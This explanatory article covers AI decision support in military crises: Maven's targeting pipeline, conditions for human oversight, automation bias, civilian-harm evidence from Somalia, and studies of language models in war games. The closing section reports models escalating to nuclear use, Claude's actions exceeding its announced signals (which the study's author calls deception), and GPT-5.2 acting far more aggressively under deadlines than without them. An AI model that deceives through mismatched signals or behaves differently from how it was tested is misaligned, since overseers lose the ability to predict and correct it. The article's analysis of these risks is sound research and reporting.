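# AI decision support in geopolitical crises and the limits of human oversight

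## What AI decision support is, and what it means for a person to oversee it

AI decision support is the use of software to gather information, rank it or propose actions while a person still makes the decision. Armed forces use it to find and rank targets, government offices use it to follow events and prepare responses, and commodity traders use it to forecast supply. The idea is older than the current wave of AI, and many of the tools still do one narrow task, such as estimating how many civilians a strike would endanger. Large language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose, have also been available on the Pentagon's classified networks since late 2024.

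The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, built by Palantir. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the think tank CSIS. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had more than 100,000 by September 2026.

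Oversight is the ability of the people responsible to understand, check, change and stop what such a system contributes to a decision. A person still decides, as defenders of these systems usually point out, but how reassuring that is depends on what the person is able to do.

### One question, three options

Suppose two navies face each other across a strait, and an analyst comes on shift at a joint headquarters at two in the morning. She asks an AI system what has changed on the northern shore since midnight. Within a minute she has a half-page summary. Three missile launchers have left their garrison, radio traffic has dropped, and a tanker has switched off its transponder. The system also lists three options: send a drone for a closer look, move the nearest warship out of range, or prepare a strike on the launchers. She reads for four minutes, opens one satellite picture, and forwards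 the second option to the watch officer with a one-line comment.

The data feeds, models and screen together form a decision-support system. The summary comes from a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually a large language model. Each option is what the military calls a course of action, one of several worked-out plans that staff present to a commander or official. If the model had searched the archive, ordered the satellite picture and queried a second database before answering, without anyone directing each step, it would have been working as an agent.

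The scene is invented, but Palantir demonstrated a similar one in 2023. In the demonstration, as CSIS describes it, an analyst questions an AI assistant about the battlefield, receives information and proposed courses of action, and sets parts of the plan in motion from the same screen. The demonstration was an advertisement for planned features. More recently, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that it remains unclear how much human checking accompanied the AI tools in the Iran war.

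By the time the analyst starts to read, the software has already left out some reports, treated some differences as changes and others as noise, and offered three options where there might have been five. The watch officer sees even less, just one option and one line. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated, whoever signs it, if a person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS therefore wants organisations to presume a decision is automated wherever their staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

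None of this makes the analyst's system an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Frequently asked questions*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The distinction matters legally because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to systems that are not weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. On a plain reading, then, the directive does not cover the analyst's system. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) argues that decision support raises issues of its own that the international talks on autonomous weapons leave out or barely explore, and asks states to consider whether it needs a separate process.

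### A short chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon founds Project Maven to bring AI to its forces. |
| 2018 | Google, an early partner, withdraws after protests by its employees. Palantir steps in soon afterwards. |
| November 2024 | Palantir announces a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Claude goes on to power the language-model functions of the Maven Smart System. |
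| January 2026 | US forces capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. American media later report that they used Claude. |
| 28 February 2026 | The Iran war begins. |

The entries up to 2024 follow CSIS, who misdate the Venezuela operation to February 2026. Euronews has the correct month.

### What a crisis changes

Much of what people know about overseeing such systems comes from offices that handle benefits, loans and job applications. A crisis is a harsher setting because time is short, information is incomplete and contested, an adversary reacts to each decision, and some errors cannot be undone.

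Armed forces create part of the time shortage themselves, because they buy these systems largely for their speed. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC warns that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and of escalation, meaning a move to a more forceful or dangerous level of conflict. RUSI worries that the mismatch in pace between people and machines can leave the technology driving human decisions.

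The adversary's reactions are easier to overlook. A system learns from past data, but each side in a conflict tries hard to behave in ways the other does not expect. The ICRC points out that training data can therefore lose their value soon after the fighting starts. Deliberate deception worsens the problem. The three launchers in the scene may be decoys, placed by someone who has a fair idea of what American software is built to detect, so the system's good record in last year's exercises is weak evidence of how well it will perform that night.

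Errors differ in how far they can be undone. A welfare office can cancel a debt notice that it sent by mistake, and a commodity trader can usually close a bad position, though at a loss. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes appeals by the people affected among its safeguards, but people killed in a missile strike cannot appeal. The check on a strike has to come before it, because a review afterwards can only help people affected by later decisions.

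### Four conditions of oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and lists four things a person needs to do this: causal power (being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. The first three together suffice for moral responsibility, so the paper equates effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

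An actual crisis desk is easier to judge by things an inspector could find: information independent of the system, time, competence, and authority to refuse. Information and competence make up epistemic access, time is a large part of what self-control requires in practice, and authority is causal power inside an organisation. Intentions are left out because an inspector cannot see them, but he can see what the organisation rewards and punishes, which belongs under authority.

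Independent information is anything the person can check the output against that did not come through the same system. The ICRC wants users to cross-check outputs against all other intelligence reasonably available, and never to base a legal assessment on the output alone. The analyst's satellite picture is a poor check by this standard because the system selected it. The picture may show whether the launchers moved, but it cannot reveal a report that the system left out, whereas a telephone call to the naval attaché might. Having many feeds does not guarantee independence either. The version of Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, and if one ranking decides what reaches the reader, a fault in that ranking affects all 179. Where several systems feed one process, an error in one can also spread to the rest, so two systems may agree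 because they share the same error.

Time is the condition one can quantify. If *n* reviewers each have *h* minutes for review and the system produces *k* proposals, each proposal gets *n* × *h* / *k* minutes. Ten people with six hours each for review can spend fifteen minutes on each of 240 proposals. If the system produces 2,400 proposals and the staff stays the same, each proposal gets ninety seconds.

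Software that takes over the gathering of data could also leave far more time for thought. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Whether the software leads to more thought depends on what commanders do with the hours saved. CSIS quote an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Most of the staff no longer needed had presumably collected information rather than made judgements. But the saving there went towards a smaller cell, and the quoted assessment contains no evidence of longer deliberation. The ICRC recommend "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at chosen points of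 the process. The EDPS list a maximum workload per shift and a rule that reviewers do nothing else while they review.

A competent reviewer has to know both the subject and the tool. The analyst should know how the other navy behaves when it is nervous, and that a language model can produce guesses and facts in the same confident prose. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised an objection in 1983, which the EDPS repeats, that organisations install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The objection is strongest where the job is a calculation too large for anyone to do in their head. It is weaker where the person knows something that is in no database, for instance that a particular garrison moves its launchers every spring for a parade.

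Sterz and colleagues ask only that the person overseeing a system know enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. Even this much knowledge takes training, and access to these systems is spreading fast. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, under an agreement of 1 October 2026. In the same month, government auditors reported that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. An outside expert in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) said the shortfall could make it harder to teach the force what these systems can and cannot do.

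Authority to refuse means that a refusal takes effect and does not ruin the person who makes it. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where everyone ignores the reviewer by default. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the power to override it, but they were overworked and short of guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS. The EDPS checklist therefore includes a written power to override and a "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system without reprisal. In a crisis, the screen also needs a place to enter a response such as "None of these, wait an hour", because that may be the right answer.

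In a chain of command, these four things can easily be split among different people. The analyst had a picture and a few minutes, while the watch officer has the authority but only one option and one line of text. If each assumes the other has done the checking, no one does it. A second review helps only if it is independent, and it isn't if both reviewers rely on the same summary.

### Approving each action, or only intervening

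A person can oversee a system's actions in two ways. When a human is "in the loop", nothing happens until a named person has accepted, changed or rejected the system's proposal, a step called human approval. The human is "on the loop" if the system proceeds unless someone stops it. The Congressional Research Service uses both phrases for weapons, but the distinction applies just as well to an agent that sends orders or moves money.

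Approval and supervision have different results when the person does nothing. If an analyst falls asleep at her desk, a system that needs her approval waits, and the headquarters loses time. If she is only supervising the system, it carries on, even when it is about to make a mistake.

The same machine can work either way, depending on the user's policy, which can change. The drone maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. For language models, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes chatbots that advise, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents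 with authority to act. Only the agents can act without a person's approval.

Approval can also become a formality without any change in policy. An approver with ninety seconds and no second source will tend to give the same answer every time. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, call such a person a "human rubber stamp".

In psychology, automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. An omission error is failing to act, or to look, because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting automated advice that was correct.

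If the launchers are decoys and the warship withdraws because of them, that is a commission error. If a small boat was laying mines that night and nobody looked because the summary left it out, that is an omission error. Human approval does little to prevent omission errors, because there is nothing on the screen to reject. Algorithm aversion might appear the following week, when an analyst who remembers the decoys dismisses a warning about real launchers. The rate at which people refuse advice therefore doesn't show whether oversight is good until somebody establishes which pieces of advice were wrong.

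## How military systems turn intelligence into proposed strikes

Suppose the target is one of the three launchers in the strait, parked beside a row of warehouses, and the headquarters watching it uses the Maven Smart System. The real screens are classified, but the route from intelligence to strike is known in outline from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, and Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the system.

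### From the data feeds to a confirmed label

Before Maven, analysts had to compare the outputs of several unconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says there were eight or nine systems. Maven combines their data on one map, which includes satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. At Central Command, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since.

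Old and new information can look much the same on a single map. The launcher's position may come from drone video two minutes old, while the label on the warehouse next to it comes from a database entry that nobody has opened in ten years. An outdated record of this sort seems to have led to the Minab school strike. Users may also see different maps, because Maven adapts the data and layout to each person's role and security clearance, as Probasco describes. This makes it possible to share the system with allies, but it also means that two officers discussing the launcher by telephone may be looking at different information without knowing it.

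Next, a computer-vision model picks out the launcher. Developers train such a model on many pictures in which people have marked the objects, until it can find similar objects in new pictures. For each candidate, the model typically produces a location, a category and a score, and the software displays the candidates whose score passes a threshold. In Maven, the analyst sees a yellow box around the vehicle. She is unlikely to find a vehicle that scored slightly too low, because it has no box. In 2022, the chief technology officer of satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures.

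Even a good model can produce boxes that are mostly wrong if the objects it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose there are 100 launchers among 100,000 lorries, and the model finds 90 per cent of the launchers while mistaking only one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. The analyst gets 90 boxes around launchers and 100 around lorries, and ten launchers have no box. Raising the threshold would put boxes around fewer lorries but would also miss more launchers.

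Models also lose accuracy when the surroundings change. The first Maven models detected objects with an accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Manson's book on the project, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Those figures are years out of date, but the problem is hard to eliminate. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. They had developers at hand and a new version of the software every 90 days, but a headquarters in the first week of a war may have neither.

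The analyst now confirms or rejects the label, a step that CSIS says Maven makes "quick and straightforward". She has to decide only whether the object is a missile launcher. She could decide correctly without knowing whether the launcher is loaded, whether it is a decoy, or who is asleep in the warehouse.

In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that the human observers had missed. Somebody still had to establish who was in it, and the detection didn't help with that. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He later said that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the US military rejected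 his claim and never released the results of a second review.

### From the label to the strike

A confirmed launcher is still only a possible target for a strike. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* describes the usual American procedure, with help from the journalist Shashank Joshi. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places that forces must not strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons and a lawyer advises, but the commander decides. Planners then use the database to draw up a war plan and orders for aircraft, up to two days ahead.

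Maven shortens parts of this procedure, including some meant to protect civilians. According to RUSI, AI tools in Maven support or perform estimates of collateral damage. Palantir's system also uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, according to a Guardian report relayed in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. If the map shows no restriction on the warehouses beside the launcher, the officer cannot tell from it whether someone examined them and found nothing or nobody examined them.

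The system then ranks what could hit the launcher. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Suppose a drone could fire in four minutes, a jet in nine and a ship in fifteen. If time counts most, the drone ranks first. But the drone may also be the only aircraft watching the mouth of the strait, in which case an experienced planner might prefer the jet or the ship. CSIS lists the criteria without their weights, so outsiders can't work out how often a small change in the weights would change the top option, and an officer in a hurry probably won't check.

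The software can work out a course of action from the chosen weapon. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven generates such plans for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munition (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The officer can read the plan, but its assumptions are harder to find, for instance that a warehouse is empty at night.

Then a person orders the strike. Stanley described this as selecting a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen, which sounds like one person making one decision. Probasco describes a workflow in which the request goes up the chain of command for approval. The two accounts are compatible, since each approver may also click on a screen. But the commander receives a label that an analyst has already confirmed, and he can't tell whether she spent five seconds or five minutes on it unless the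 system records and displays the time. He learns of her doubts about the warehouse only if she writes them down and someone passes them on.

Finally, analysts use drone and satellite images to assess the damage, and store their assessments in Maven. The images can show that the launcher is burning, but they are much worse at showing who was inside a collapsed building. Errors in the assessments can affect later strikes because the weapon recommendations take into account how weapons performed against similar targets, as The Guardian reported, again according to The Decoder. If the assessments record destroyed launchers more reliably than dead civilians, a weapon will look better than it is each time it comes up for selection. There are also fewer people who might correct such records. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports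 that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

### What language models add

A computer-vision model finds a launcher in a picture. A language model lets the analyst ask, "Which launchers on the northern shore have moved at night this month?" and get an answer in a sentence. Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns in them over time. Language models are also used to draft text, such as possible courses of action.

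Palantir's documents describe several tools of this kind. One, Maven Threads, analyses documents that users upload. Another lets people build functions on top of a language model without writing code, and a third helps with the slow process of deciding which intelligence the United States may share with which ally. Palantir also offers agents inside Maven. During the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool that summarised State Department cables likely to affect its work, such as those on overflight restrictions. This account comes from The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which is based on an interview with a single official. The official estimated that about half of the 33 tools the command prototyped were still in use afterwards.

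The two kinds of model make different mistakes, so a reviewer has to check them differently. If the vision model puts a yellow box around a milk lorry, the analyst can see the mistake in the picture. But if a language model writes that launchers moved on four nights before earlier attacks, she can't tell from the sentence whether it was three nights, or whether two of the "launchers" were lorries that the vision model had mislabelled. She would have to check the detections, and then the pictures behind them. In the invented example above, more than half of the boxes were false alarms, so even a competent search for patterns would mostly have found patterns in lorry traffic.

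People can check a few sentences against the original documents, but they can't check everything. Officials told Terrill that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 25,000 people an eight-hour shift. Much of that text must therefore reach people only as summaries, if at all.

### What is known about Claude's part in Iran

Anthropic's model Claude is well established as a supplier of Maven's language functions, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes its role as letting people use the system in ordinary language. Accounts of what Claude did during the war are less solid. Stanley spoke on the record about Maven, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, about "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sift data in seconds, but neither statement, as published, mentions Claude. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon and Palantir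 declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

The more specific claims have no named source. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, but it doesn't identify the newspaper's sources. Klare writes, without attribution, that Maven combined with Claude can review damage reports and produce new target lists in minutes. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* makes the strongest claim, also without citing anyone, that Claude itself ranks targets and assesses strikes.

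Forecast International disagrees, saying that Claude coordinates other modules in some unspecified way but does not detect objects or directly recommend targets. It says Maven could probably work without Claude, though operators would have to do more steps manually. This account rests largely on Joshi's reporting, and Forecast International calls its own picture of Maven's structure somewhat speculative.

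Both versions may be right. The Post's claim, as relayed, is about "the system", so it would still hold if older software ranked the targets and officers read the ranking through Claude. That seems the more likely reading, but the published evidence isn't enough to confirm it. An officer would need to know which software produced the ranking, because they can check one calculated from fixed criteria by recalculating it, while a language model may give a different ranking the next time someone asks. The Pentagon is replacing Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use, so which software does each task may change again.

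### The speed figures and their origins

Published estimates of Maven's speedup range from fivefold to about a thousandfold. They differ mainly because people measured different things.

| Reported gain | What it compares | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Targets struck in the first 24 hours in Iran, against what was possible before Maven | CSIS, without a calculation |
| Tenfold, and a further fivefold | Targeting speed with computer vision, and the addition from language models | An anonymous official in Manson's book |
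| About a hundredfold | Staff in a targeting cell | Probasco, on army exercises |
| From 12 hours to under a minute | Passing on targeting information | Republic World, unsourced |
| From four or five staff-hours to 15 seconds | Summarising a day of aircraft and cargo movements | One official, in The Vanguard USA |

The comparison of staff numbers has the best documentation, though even that is modest. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one exercise. The corps had practised in stages, from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco does not explain how anyone established that the corps's 20 people matched the 2,000 used in the Iraq war, and deliberately omits details of the system because it is in operational use. Later accounts tend to leave out the word "exercise". No civilians live beside a practice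 target, so the comparison provides evidence about staffing and throughput but very little about judgement.

A general confirmed to C4ISRNET the "under a minute" figure in the fourth row, for what he called the "target pass". This is one hand-off in a longer chain, so speeding it up has a limited effect on the total time. Suppose the hand-off used to take twelve hours and human review one hour. Cutting the hand-off to one minute makes it 720 times faster, but the whole chain becomes only about thirteen times faster, going from thirteen hours to sixty-one minutes. The review's share of the total rises from 8 per cent to 98 per cent, so almost all further time savings would have to come from shortening the review.

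Estimates of the number of Maven users are easier to reconcile. CSIS inferred roughly 80,000 for 2026 by combining the May 2025 figure of 20,000 with Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, later put the number for January 2026 at about 50,000, as Harper reported. Doubling every six months from 20,000 gives almost exactly that figure, which supports Palantir's claim. But many of these users don't work on targeting. The Marines, for example, use Maven to file routine situation reports.

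### Why the strike rate does not reveal the review time

The United States says it struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The first figure works out to one target every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't measure how long anyone had to think about each target.

The time per proposal also depends on the number of reviewers and how long each of them has, and outsiders can't work out either from the strike rate. Suppose 200 people had reviewed the first 1,000 targets over the month before the war, working eight hours a day. Each target would have received 48 staff-hours of review. If the same 200 people had reviewed them all on the day of the strikes, in twelve-hour shifts, each target would have received under two and a half staff-hours. With ten people that day, it would have received about seven minutes.

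Even the number of proposals is uncertain, because a count of strikes leaves out the targets that reviewers rejected. If they rejected three out of four, they examined 4,000 targets to strike 1,000, and had a quarter of the time per target that one would estimate from the strikes alone. A high rejection rate would suggest that reviewers were exercising independent judgment, but also that their workload was heavier.

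The busiest day does not necessarily have the weakest checks, because staff can prepare the targets for an opening day long in advance. After that day, the pace fell to between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate that Newsmax cites, and the average over the 38 days was about 340. Staff presumably found more of the later targets during the fighting and had less time to examine them. They may have reviewed the early targets for longer, but with older data.

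To find out, an investigator would need a log showing when each target entered the system, who opened which source and for how long, and how many candidates people turned down. No such log from Iran is public, but the army's ambitions give some idea of where practice is heading. Probasco reports that army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people worked at that rate and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

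### Somalia before and after Maven

Good evidence that Maven makes strikes more accurate, as its supporters claim, would make its speed easier to accept. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm and has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, looked for such evidence there. Maven arrived at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson. In an analysis published with The Intercept in November 2026, Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the main results.

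| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from the higher toll per strike, which rose by a third to 0.52. The second figure is less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, and a single night with many deaths could change the average considerably.

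It is unclear whether Maven caused any of this. Shortly before it arrived, Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more widely. Each of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises a separate investigation that used Airwars data on 884 operations. The investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and found especially heavy losses at night and in the early morning.

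A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. One exception came after American strikes in Iraq, when Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said computer vision had helped find the targets. According to Airwars, up to three civilians were reportedly killed, and the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty.

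The counts are also disputed. US Africa Command confirms only six civilian deaths over its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*. The choice of count matters because six deaths would leave almost nothing to compare. In response to the analysis, Palantir said that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures. The Intercept's article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

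The analysis counts against the assumption that better detection means fewer civilian deaths. If a system is meant to find more targets, total civilian deaths can rise even as each strike becomes somewhat safer. But the analysis can't show that Maven made strikes in Somalia deadlier, and The Intercept doesn't claim that it does. The software was also an early version, without language models, so the numbers are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy.

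### Other countries' systems

NATO's communications agency acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Forecast International, and members of the alliance had practised with it in an American exercise in 2023. NATO's version shares the basic design, so it probably shares many of the blind spots. NATO members may use it more cautiously. RUSI notes that several Western armed forces require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, but how they interpret those terms depends a lot on each country's usual practice.

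Unlike the system in the launcher example, Israel's best-known system, Lavender, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Membership of an armed group is much harder to see than whether a vehicle is a launcher, and a reviewer cannot confirm it from a picture. Republic World gives Lavender a "10% false positive rate" without citing a source. Strictly, this would mean that the system wrongly marked a tenth of all the people who were not militants, which in a population of two million would be close to 200,000. The figure presumably means that one in ten of the people it marked was not a militant. Anyone quoting an error rate for such a system therefore needs to know what it is a percentage of.

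Ukraine built its own shared battlefield map, Delta, which combines drone video with reports from troops and other sources. RUSI names Ukraine, China, Russia and the UK among the countries whose armed forces have made AI integral to modernising their targeting, but it does not describe the workflow or give user numbers or error rates for any of them. For China in particular, that is too little information to judge whether an officer has more or less time to refuse a target than an American one.

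## What models advise policymakers to do in a crisis

A launcher beside a warehouse is a military problem at first, but by morning the news will have reached a foreign ministry, where someone has to decide whether to summon the ambassador, warn shipping, ask allies for help or say nothing yet. The analyst on the night shift could at least compare a yellow box with a picture. A diplomat who asks a language model what to do about the launcher has nothing similar to check the answer against, and may not find out for months whether the advice was good.

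Researchers have directly tested the advice models give, mostly by putting them through invented crises and counting how often they choose force. Some of the results are alarming, but it is easy to read too much into them because nearly all come from games and multiple-choice questions.

### What governments say they use

The CIA has spoken publicly about its use of AI, though much of what it has said concerns plans. At an event on 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that nobody at the agency took part in writing it. Ellis also said the CIA will build AI "co-workers" into all its platforms for analysts within two years. The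 agency wants them to help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays reporting by Politico. The agency also tested 300 AI projects over the past year, in areas such as data processing and translation.

Ellis promised that the co-workers would not do the analysts' thinking and that people would go on making the important decisions. But drafting assessments and verifying their findings is a good part of an analyst's thinking. If one assistant does both, the analyst also loses an independent check. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal, warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that the models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong.

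The State Department published a data and AI strategy in September 2025, and the Pentagon announced an AI platform called GenAI.mil that December. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites both as signs that language models are entering diplomacy and defence, but neither shows that a model has written an options paper during a crisis. Transportation Command's tool for summarising cables is a firmer example of use, though summarising cables is different from recommending policy.

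Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, state that the US government already uses language models for scenario planning and for suggesting courses of action. They give a hypothetical example in which a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Models can also play the adversary in a planning exercise, and Kenneth Payne of King's College London has built a detailed game of this kind as academic research.

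Outsiders are unlikely to learn more, because governments don't want rivals to know which tasks they give to a model, and suppliers don't want to publish its failures. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that the public therefore knows least about the most important uses. Pozniak and Sania screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 publications from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Such a search can miss papers with uninformative titles, but a check of 500 rejected records found no more evaluations.

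### A nuclear crisis, played 21 times

Much of the current worry comes from two 2024 studies of models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play eight nations through a two-week crisis. Elbaum and Panter report that all the models were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons, and that GPT-4-Base was the worst. It was also the only one not trained on human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and developers retrain it towards the better ones. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive.

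In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, publicly signalled what it intended, and privately chose what to do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne placed the options on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw them only in words.

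Because signals and actions were separate, Payne could measure how often they matched. They did so 75 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2, 72 per cent for Claude and 50 per cent for Gemini. Claude's signals were reliable at low levels of force, but once nuclear weapons came into play, its actions usually went further than it had announced. Payne calls this cunning deception, which may be too strong. The passage he quotes as Claude's acknowledgement of the strategy explains why it went beyond the move it expected from its opponent, and doesn't mention misleading anyone. The game required an explanation of that kind every turn. Whether or not this was deception, the mismatch matters to officials because a model's stated plan can be a poor guide to what it will recommend next.

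Each model held a seat in 14 games, counting both seats when it played itself. The table turns Payne's percentages into counts.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Tactical nuclear use or above (450+) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic strikes or above (850+) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
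| Full strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1, by choice | 2, both by accident |

The accidents come from a rule that Payne added to imitate misunderstandings and technical failures. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and the rule moved that choice up one step, to full war. In another it chose several tactical strikes on military targets, and the rule moved that choice up three steps. The main text is clear that GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war itself, although some of the paper's footnotes say it did. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of its game.

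The share of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon may be a little lower than the 95 per cent that Payne reports for tactical nuclear use. That figure comes from the table's second row, which counts everything from 450 upwards, including the threats at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat without the game having crossed into nuclear use. The share would still be very high by human standards, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

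GPT-5.2's change in behavior under deadlines is the most troubling of Payne's results for anyone who wants to test a model before relying on it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against another model, and its highest action was typically to move tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight, and its highest action typically fell between a threat against major cities and a final warning before a strategic strike. An agency could test such a model without time pressure, find it almost too cautious, and then consult it just before an ultimatum expires, when it may be much more willing to escalate.

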